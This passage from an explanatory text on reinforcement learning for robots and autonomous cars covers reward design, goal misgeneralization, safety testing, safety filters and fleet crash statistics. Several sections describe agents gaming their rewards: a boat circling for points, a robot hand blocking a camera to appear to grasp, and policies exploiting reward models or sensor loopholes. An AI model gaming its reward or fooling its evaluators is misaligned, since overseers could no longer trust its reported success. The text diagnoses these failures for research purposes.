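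Dohare and colleagues tested two remedies on the ant. A penalty on large weights helped, but it eventually made the weights so small that the ant couldn't commit to a good way of walking. *Continual backpropagation*, combined with a weaker version of that penalty, worked better. At each step, it gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of the units that contribute least. Other methods reset a whole network, which would be dangerous on a physical robot if that network controlled the motors before it had relearned the task. *AltNet* describes a method that uses several networks and resets them one at a time, so that the others keep what they have learned.

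Abrupt changes may also make the problem look worse than it would be in practice. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that networks can keep their plasticity when conditions change gradually, and that blending one task into the next helps even when the underlying change is sudden. A robot's joints wear gradually, but it may also step from carpet onto ice. Gradual change can't fully solve the problem, though, because the ant also stopped learning on a floor that never changed.

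The usual solution is to discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together. RECAP similarly restarts both the policy and the value network from their pre-trained versions in every round, then trains them on all the data collected for the task. Amin and colleagues found this useful for preventing drift.

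## Why do trained systems pursue something other than what was meant?

The Tartu car that steered around a red light earned a high reward for doing so, so the fault was in the reward. A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, or perform poorly in new surroundings. These failures can look the same to an observer, because in each case the car or robot does something nobody wanted.

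To tell them apart, engineers can use the training reward function to calculate what the unwanted behaviour earns. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a careful way to do this. Engineers calculate the return of the recorded behaviour, change the recording as little as possible to remove the unwanted part, and calculate the return again. If the worse behaviour earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. If it earns less, engineers can next check whether the system still acts competently.

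| Training reward for the unwanted behaviour | Is the behaviour competent? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| High | Usually | Wrong reward |
| Low | Yes, but it achieves something else | Wrong goal |
| Low | No | Lost competence |

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) separates the first two rows in the same way. By this test, KataGo's losses to the ring attack are lost competence, because a lost game earned the lowest possible reward and a player with a few months' practice might have avoided the losing moves.

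Bugs can produce similar symptoms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests checking whether all the observations are correct and whether a scripted policy can reproduce any physically impossible behaviour, which would point to a fault in the simulator. It also recommends recording the real measure of success separately from the training reward. Without that record, reward gained through a loophole looks the same as real improvement.

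### A boat that never finished its race

A well-known case of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that they should finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned from the score. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

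The arithmetic of discounting shows how a loop can beat a finish. Suppose the boat gets a bonus of 1 now and another every five steps, with γ = 0.95. Circling forever is worth

1 + 0.95⁵ + 0.95¹⁰ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95⁵) = 4.42

If finishing immediately earns a reward of 3, circling is still the better choice for the boat. A finish 20 steps away would have to earn more than 12.3 to be better than circling, even though finishing is the purpose of the race. Lowering the discount factor γ to 0.9 reduces the value of circling to 2.44, which makes an immediate finish better. The discount factor, which engineers often choose to make learning easier, can therefore determine whether the boat races at all.

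A better learning algorithm wouldn't have helped in CoastRunners. It might have found the lagoon sooner.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add bonuses for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*, because a reward that comes only at the end is hard to learn from. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal, but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

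Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a *potential* Φ(s), such as minus its distance from the goal, and adds the following to the ordinary reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* include a small example without discounting. Each step along a row of states gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step forward raises that step's reward to 2, while a step back still gives −1. Each round trip back and forth therefore earns 1, and enough of them earn more than reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in potential, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, a step forward still gives 2 but a step back gives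 −4. A round trip then totals −2, as it did before shaping.

Over a whole episode of T steps, the potentials in the middle cancel out, and the bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential is 0 wherever an episode can end, shaping changes the return by −Φ(first state), whatever the agent does. For the same reason, every action value in a state s falls by Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. By the theorem, the original and shaped problems therefore have the same optimal policies, and near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. The condition about endings matters in practice because if a time limit stops the episode in a state with a high potential, and the program treats this as a real ending, the agent can gain by being there when time runs out.

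The theorem doesn't guarantee that the original reward was right. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that isn't potential-based. If a potential-based bonus replaced them, the agent would gain nothing by circling, but the game's score doesn't directly reward progress around the course, so someone would still have to add a reward for finishing.

Potential-based shaping also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its initial value estimates. A potential is therefore a first guess at the value function, and how much it helps depends on how good the guess is. The ideal potential is v∗, which nobody has before solving the task. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential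 Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in learning speed over ordinary shaping, though the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale.

Other kinds of bonus can be harmless, but Ng and colleagues showed that any of them may change the optimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* call this a partial converse because its proof also relies on an assumption about how states can follow one another.

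### What driving rewards actually reward

Knox and colleagues reviewed the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, and studied ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. They proposed eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | What the review found |
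|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a way of driving instead of measuring results? | 13 of 19 clearly did, and 2 more arguably did |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 scored a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver has |
| Does the trained policy exploit a loophole? | Nothing catastrophic, but one car kept to the middle of the track when another line was better |
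| Does it leave out results that matter? | No count; passenger comfort is one example |
| Does it count a result twice? | No count; penalties for collisions and for repairs would overlap |
| Did the designers adjust it until the agent behaved well? | Yes, in all 8 cases where they described the process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the problem's definition? | 9 of 10 did |

The risk check works like the junction example, where the rewards made a 3% chance of a crash acceptable. Suppose a reward function gives 1 per kilometre and subtracts 100 for a collision. A successful 10-kilometre trip earns 10, a crash halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95, and a parked car earns 0. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked are equally good when

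10p − 95(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 0.905, or 9.5 successful trips per crash. Counting the half trip before the crash, the car drives 100 kilometres per collision. Any policy that crashes less often than that scores better than a parked car. Gigaflow's researchers cite 829,000 kilometres per collision for human drivers in the United States, and raising the threshold to that level would require a penalty of 829,000. With a penalty of only 4, a car that was certain to crash halfway would still earn 1 and beat a parked car. Seven of the nine reward functions contain this mistake.

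One practical argument for low penalties is that an untrained car crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues would keep the true penalty in the task definition but use a smaller one early in training, raising it as the car improves. Hwangbo and colleagues did something similar with ANYmal's penalties on effort.

The review covers research papers from before 2021, including one about a racing game, where road-safety standards don't apply. It doesn't show which rewards companies use. But rewarding a style of driving is still common. Gigaflow's reward from 2025 includes a term for staying centred in the lane, which fits the review's definition of shaping and can discourage a car from moving over to give a cyclist more room.

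### Rewards that come from a camera

A robot's reward often depends on someone or something judging images. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched a robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it was holding an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it.

Programs that judge images miss similar errors. *CriticHack* (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy to open a drawer, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera images against an instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own signal for task completion increased success without making the robot open the wrong drawer more often. A second reward model had the same effect as Robometer, and the problem also appeared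 on a physical robot.

This could have happened even if Robometer scored the right drawer higher than the wrong one. Suppose an attempt that opens nothing scores 0.1, one that opens the wrong drawer 0.7 and one that opens the right drawer 0.9. Replacing an attempt that opens nothing with either of the others raises the average score, so training can make both more common. A team that watched only the success rate would see an improvement. *CriticHack* proposes comparing such scores on the initial policy's attempts, which could reveal the problem before training starts.

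In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model scored a robot's attempts to assemble a nut and often marked them as successful too early. The reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

Faulty sensors can create loopholes too. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) built some into simulated control tasks. To imitate a sensor that fails under impact, one task gave a running robot a bonus of ten times the contact force when it hit the ground hard enough at speed. In another task, the robot could tamper with its reward by reaching a particular region. Random actions rarely led there, but a standard algorithm consistently found the loophole once a target happened to lie inside the region. A loophole can therefore go unnoticed through much of training and then come to dominate the robot's behavior.

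### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random place.

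The agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training the agents always reached the coin and the right-hand end together, so pursuing either one earned the same reward.

An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so without a baseline, its success rate could be mistaken for some ability to find coins. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, compared with a baseline of 55.5%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

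Varying the coin's position in training largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it far less often, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in testing. A maze game required more variation. Its mouse had learned to find cheese in the top right corner and kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training.

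A system can learn a substitute goal that matches the real one imperfectly. In another game, agents collected keys and earned a reward for each chest they opened with one. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

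The 2% result is encouraging, but it requires designers to think of moving the coin. If only one level in 1,000 had the coin elsewhere, an agent that missed it there would still average 9.99 out of 10, so ordinary training would do little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a different objective, which judges a policy by the level where its *regret* is largest. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets, so an agent that misses the coin on the unusual level has a regret of 10 there. This can only help if the possible training levels include such a level.

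### Is "goal" the right word?

One can describe the CoinRun result without mentioning goals. In training, moving right was followed by reward, and the network learned that correlation. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" for behaviour that looks goal-directed, and they say their experiments don't show a network running its own optimization process.

One formal test compares two explanations for a recorded path. The first is that an agent was maximizing some reward function, and the second is that an arbitrary policy with no such aim produced the path. Researchers calculated the probability of each in a small grid world. When the agent walked to the place where its target used to be, the first explanation had a probability of 99.99%. When it got stuck after starting from an unfamiliar square, the probability was 7%. The calculation requires prior assumptions about which reward functions are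 plausible, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Evidence from inside the CoinRun agent suggests that it did not store a single goal. Its critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no measurable difference to them. When the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving the character right and through the wall in all 114 cases. So the two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin, roughly "be at the wall" for the critic and "move right" for the actor.

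The description "move right" still predicts the agent's route through levels it has never seen, past obstacles in new places, and what it does at a wall that it could never cross in training. A fixed sequence of button presses would explain none of this. The word "goal" is a useful summary of such predictions, but it doesn't establish that the network represents an aim or would find new ways to achieve it.

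Whether a goal is wrong also depends on what the designers intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered, so this choice is a mistake only if the designers meant the agent to follow the shape.

### How many levels are enough?

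The CoinRun agents kept their skills because they had practised on a wide variety of levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much variety this takes. Their benchmark, Procgen, randomly generates levels for 16 games, including CoinRun. They trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each, and tested them on new levels from the same generator.

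Agents trained on small sets of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones in almost every game. It took as many as 10,000 training levels for them to do equally well on both. In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the set was large enough, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set usually makes the training examples harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think that a large set contains enough easy levels to prepare the agent for hard ones. Larger networks also generalized better.

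They also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, as in a traditional video game. The agents learned to complete the first several levels in most games, but testing them with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

More levels don't prevent goal misgeneralization, however. The agent in *CoinRun* trained on 100,000 levels and still ran past the coin, because every level had it in the same place. Small training sets also remain a problem. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that algorithms such as PPO still do significantly better on training levels than on test levels in all the Procgen games. Its own experiments use 200 training levels.

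### Uncertainty about which environment this is

Procgen's test levels come from the same generator as its training levels. In supervised learning, the standard advice would then be to fit the training data well with a suitable network. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) that this isn't enough when an agent acts over many steps.

In one thought experiment, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reading the map is the optimal policy there. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is better in a new zoo. Ordinary training would never favour the windows, because they are the worse choice in every training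 zoo.

The map shows exactly where the otters are, so the robot's observations are sufficient in the ordinary sense. It lacks the correct rule for reading them. After limited training, many rules fit the data equally well, and each corresponds to a different possible environment. Ghosh and colleagues therefore treat a new episode as a POMDP whose hidden state includes the identity of the environment. If D is the training data and M a possible environment, the expected return in testing is

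J(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

The equation averages over all the environments that are still possible, weighting each by its probability given the data. It assumes that the initial beliefs about them were reasonable. The problem is called an *epistemic POMDP* because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge.

A test of the idea used a game in which an agent guesses what an image shows. Each wrong guess subtracts 1 from the agent's total reward, and the agent keeps guessing until it is right. A DQN agent that guessed wrong on a new image repeated the same guess indefinitely. It had learned the correct label for every training image, so it had never needed a second guess.

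Suppose an image has two possible labels, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. An agent that remembers its guesses tries the more likely label first and then the other, and averages 0.1 wrong guesses. An agent without memory can't do this, and if it always picked the more likely label, it would never finish 10% of images, so it has to guess at random. Its best policy is to choose each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, 75% and 25% here, which averages 0.6 wrong guesses.

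So the best policy for new environments generally needs memory or, without it, some randomness, even if the best policy in each known environment needs neither. This may help explain why recurrent networks, which OpenAI used for its robot hand, often generalize better. An entropy bonus also adds randomness, but the amount doesn't depend on how uncertain the agent should be, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that the bonus can fail badly.

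Their practical method, LEEP, trains four policies with PPO, each on its own random sample of the training levels. A penalty discourages each policy from straying too far from a combined policy, which favors any action that at least one of the four is likely to take. They tested LEEP on four Procgen games with large gaps between training and test scores, using 200 training levels. It clearly beat PPO on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. Four policies only crudely approximate all the possible environments, and LEEP's policies have no memory, so the experiment tests only part of the theory.

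When PPO trained on only 50 levels of the maze game, its score on new levels fell until it was worse than that of the random policy it had started from. The gap between training and test scores wouldn't reveal this without a score for random play. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) raises the issue of this missing baseline, along with the rule for choosing actions and the randomness left in the policy. The rule for choosing actions could matter because, as in the guessing game, the same network may get stuck if it always takes its most likely action but eventually succeed if it samples actions according to their probabilities.

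## How can failures be found and contained before they do harm?

Testing a policy on held-out game levels measures its average performance on new levels, but an average can hide a small group of situations in which the policy often fails. Suppose a self-driving car crashes on 10% of trips over ice and on no other trips, and one trip in 1,000 involves ice. On average, it crashes once in 10,000 trips. A test of 10,000 random trips would include about ten on ice and have a 37% chance of ending without a crash. In a city with ice on one trip in five, the same car would crash on 2% of trips, 200 times as often.

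Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, found large differences of this kind in Autoware, an open-source driving system. They tested 14 driving skills with 783 simulated cases and ran each case three times. Autoware collided in about 22% of runs. It had no collisions on six of the skills, but when a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crosswalk, it hit them in 79% of runs. Liu and colleagues deliberately included many dangerous cases, so the 22% isn't a crash rate for ordinary driving. They don't present Autoware as trained by reinforcement learning, but they test the software as a black box, so the same tests would work on a learned policy.

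### What a test without failures shows

If every trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit for p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If those trials consist of 100 scenes repeated 100 times each, and the outcome depends mainly on the scene, they provide little more evidence than 100 trials, and the upper limit is closer to 3%.

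The limit also applies only to the mix of situations tested. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) therefore defines the failure probability for a scenario drawn at random from those the car will meet in operation. Testing in several kinds of traffic, as BehaviorBench does, widens the sample, but a test that includes no icy roads gives no limit for driving on ice.

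Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to traffic deaths. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a car with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have a 45% chance of at least one death in the first 275 million miles. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

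According to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, nobody would put a car on the road with no evidence except its mileage, so it is more realistic to calculate how much accident-free driving adds to the confidence that engineers already have from their precautions. The result depends on how good that earlier evidence is.

### Searching for rare failures

Training an adversary revealed weaknesses in KataGo that ordinary opponents hadn't found, and the same idea works for driving software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation while another vehicle cut in ahead of it. The planner uses rules and optimization, but the adversary learned with soft actor-critic. At each step, the adversary shifted where the truck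 perceived the other vehicle to be. Its reward was higher for shifts that were more likely under an assumed model of sensor noise. If the episode ended without a collision, the adversary received a penalty that grew with the smallest distance between the vehicles.

With random noise, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs, which is consistent with a collision rate of up to 0.15%. The trained adversary caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but that figure measures how well the adversary learned its task, not how often the truck would crash. The adversary also kept finding much the same failure, using very unlikely noise.

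A second method generated noise patterns, kept the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, trained a generative model on those, and repeated the process. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but its noise was more varied and more probable. Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine as unavoidable, because the truck physically could not have braked hard enough, and blamed the planner for the other five.

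The number of failures a search finds is a poor measure of safety, and some of the failures may be duplicates. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examined 52 scenarios from one search and found only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from them only in objects that didn't affect the car's driving.

*Importance sampling* can estimate how often failures happen as well as find them. It makes rare events common in the simulation and then gives each one less weight. Suppose another driver runs a red light in one of every 100,000 crossings, and the car crashes in 20% of those cases. The true crash rate is two in a million, so observing 100 crashes would take about 50 million ordinary simulations. If the simulator instead makes the other driver run the light half the time, 1,000 simulations produce about 100 crashes. Each crash then counts for only

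0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002

The estimate is 100 × 0.00002 / 1,000, which is again two in a million. Its accuracy depends on the assumed frequency. If drivers actually run the light in one of every 10,000 crossings, the estimate is ten times too low. It also omits any kind of crash that the simulator never generates.

Liu and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate Autoware's crash rate. They made the simulated drivers around it perform dangerous manoeuvres more often than real drivers do, then weighted the results to correct for this. From about 3,500 laps of a simulated test site, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The test also revealed a fault, which Autoware's developers fixed. When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck, depending on the exact positions of the two vehicles.

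Before the test, Liu and colleagues had checked that their simulated human traffic crashed about as often as real traffic, 2.93 times per million miles compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match doesn't show that the simulated drivers respond realistically to a car that drives unlike a person. Autoware also received the exact positions of other road users, so the estimate leaves out perception errors. Ordinary simulation would also have produced plenty of crashes at a rate of one per 330 miles, and importance sampling matters more when a car is nearly as safe as a human driver.

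*Subset simulation* divides a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common. For example, one scene in ten might bring two cars close together, and one in ten of those might bring them closer still. Six such steps reach a probability of one in a million. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already use similar techniques, but named scenarios with many variables as a key limitation.

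### Correcting a simulator with real trials

The remaining problem is that all these estimates describe a simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measured the simulator's error by running some trials both in simulation and on a real robot arm. The corrected estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials

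Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 60 paired trials, it succeeds 78% of the time in simulation and 65% on the robot. Subtracting this 13-point gap from 80% gives an estimated real success rate of 67%.

In one experiment, researchers tested a robot arm that had learned by imitating people to put a tomato on a plate. They tested it on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each estimate used 60 of these objects, in five starting positions each, and up to 700 additional simulated objects. Scores ranged from 0 to 1. The 90% confidence interval for the average real-world score was 0.187 wide with real trials alone and 0.16 wide with simulation added. Adding simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25%.

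The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. For a second policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59, and the method saved just over 20% of real trials. When the researchers left out a starting position that was hard both in simulation and on the robot, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. The simulated scores had separated hard positions from easy ones, but they didn't predict which attempts would fail among the easy ones.

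*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of correction with simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones. An interval 0.16 wide can help a team choose between two policies but is too wide to show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts.

### Limiting risk during training

Since testing can't find every failure, engineers also try to keep failures from causing harm. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the policy maximizes its return while keeping a separate cost, such as the collision rate, below a limit d:

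maximize J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

A common method subtracts λ × C(π) from the return. It raises λ when C(π) is above the limit and lowers it when C(π) is below. At the junction without lights, engineers could then choose an acceptable collision rate, and training would find the penalty needed to reach it.

The constraint limits the average collision rate in the training environment. If the limit is one collision in 1,000 crossings, a policy can meet it by crashing in one of every ten crossings at the most dangerous 1% of junctions. Very low limits are also hard to enforce. If the limit is one in a million and the true rate is ten times that, a batch of 10,000 crossings still has a 90% chance of containing no collision, so training will usually lower the penalty when it should raise it.

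### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector can warn during operation that the policy is facing something unlike its training data. One type measures how much the outputs differ among several networks trained for the same task from different random seeds. Another measures how far a network's internal signals are from those the training data produced.

Both methods need a threshold. A detector that checks ten images per second and wrongly flags 0.1% of familiar ones raises 36 false alarms an hour. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs through. Networks trained on the same data may also agree on the same wrong answer, just as many versions of KataGo misjudged the same ring-shaped groups. A road covered in black ice may look like an ordinary wet road, so the image can be familiar even though the car will respond very differently to the brakes.

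### A filter for braking distance

A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the motors. It uses a model to predict the result of each proposed action, and replaces the action if it would leave no safe way out. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the safe way out is to brake to a stop. With speed v, a delay t before the brakes act, and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

v × t + v² / (2a)

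Suppose the car is driving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the delay is half a second, and the filter assumes a dry road that allows a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. The car then needs 7.5 + 16.1 = 23.6 metres to stop. With a 2-metre margin, the filter requires a gap of 25.6 metres.

The filter checks ten times a second, and the car moves 1.5 metres between checks. If the obstacle is 30 metres away and the policy's next action is to keep going, the gap at the next check will be 28.5 metres, so the filter allows it. At 27 metres, the next gap would be 25.5 metres, so the filter brakes immediately. The car stops 3.4 metres before the obstacle.

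On packed snow, the same brakes might achieve only 3 metres per second squared. The car now needs 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 metres. The filter still waits until the gap is 27 metres, and 7.5 of those pass before the brakes act. The car hits the obstacle at

√(15² − 2 × 3 × 19.5) = 10.4 metres per second

or about 37 km/h. The filter worked exactly as designed, but its model of the road was wrong. Always assuming snow would make the car brake for obstacles 47 metres away even on dry roads. Estimating the friction while driving would be better, but the car learns little about its grip until it brakes or turns hard.

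A filter can also fail because it has the wrong position for the obstacle. In the truck experiment, the noise affected the other vehicle's perceived position, so a filter using that position would have made the same error.

A filter's warning time depends on its threshold. In the nine collisions that the second search method found, the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds an average of 2.24 seconds before impact. The braking needed to avoid a crash exceeded 7 metres per second squared only 0.23 seconds before impact, too late for brakes with a half-second delay. But the earlier warning would also have gone off in ten runs that ended without a collision.

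### When the fallback takes over

A *fallback controller* is a simpler program that takes over when a detector or filter raises an alarm. It might make a car slow down and pull over, or make a walking robot lower its body to the ground. The fallback needs its own model of where and how it can stop safely, because a robot with two feet in the air, for example, can't simply freeze. The threshold for handing over control must also be set so that the fallback takes over while a safe stop is still possible.

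Stopping can also be dangerous. In one of Liu's tests, Autoware was turning left on a green light when it stopped and blocked the junction. It had predicted that a car on the crossing road would drive through a red light, because its prediction module didn't account for traffic lights. A fallback that stopped whenever a collision was predicted would have done the same.

Extra layers of protection help less if they share a weakness. If a detector and a filter each miss 1% of dangerous situations, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same situation only once in 10,000. But if both rely on the same camera, they may fail together when fog obscures its view.

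### What fleet data can establish

Fleets now cover enough distance to measure some crash rates directly. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact* page, the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo counts crashes from the reports it must file with the US road-safety regulator, and compares them with police-reported human crashes in the same areas:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
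|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, where the human rate would predict about 58. Chance alone can't explain a difference that large.

The methods come from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction in that study was in crashes between vehicles at junctions. In Waymo's newer figures, junction crashes with injuries are down 96%, but rear-end crashes with injuries are down only 48%.

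Insurance claims provide a separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison included only people driving recent cars, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

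This is strong evidence that Waymo's service has had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where it operates. The comparison covers the whole service, including the remote staff who advise the cars in unusual situations, so it doesn't show how safe any learned policy would be by itself. It leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human rates include drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo couldn't adjust those rates for the time of day.

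Waymo also says it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Its total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's calculation assumes a test with no deaths and uses the national death rate for all roads.

Results from one city may not hold in another. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco but 65% below it in Los Angeles. In Atlanta, Waymo has had no crashes with serious injuries in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers there have 0.22 such crashes per million miles, so at their rate we would expect about two over that distance, with a 15% chance of none. The 95% upper confidence bound on Waymo's rate is 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate. The Atlanta record alone therefore can't show that Waymo causes fewer serious injuries there.

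The totals also combine many software versions. A new version could introduce a fault that hardly changes them, or one that doesn't appear in crash statistics, such as driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo relies on separate tests before release to decide whether a new version is ready. It would take about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show from road data alone that a new version causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so they could cover that distance within weeks, but only by using the new version on public roads.
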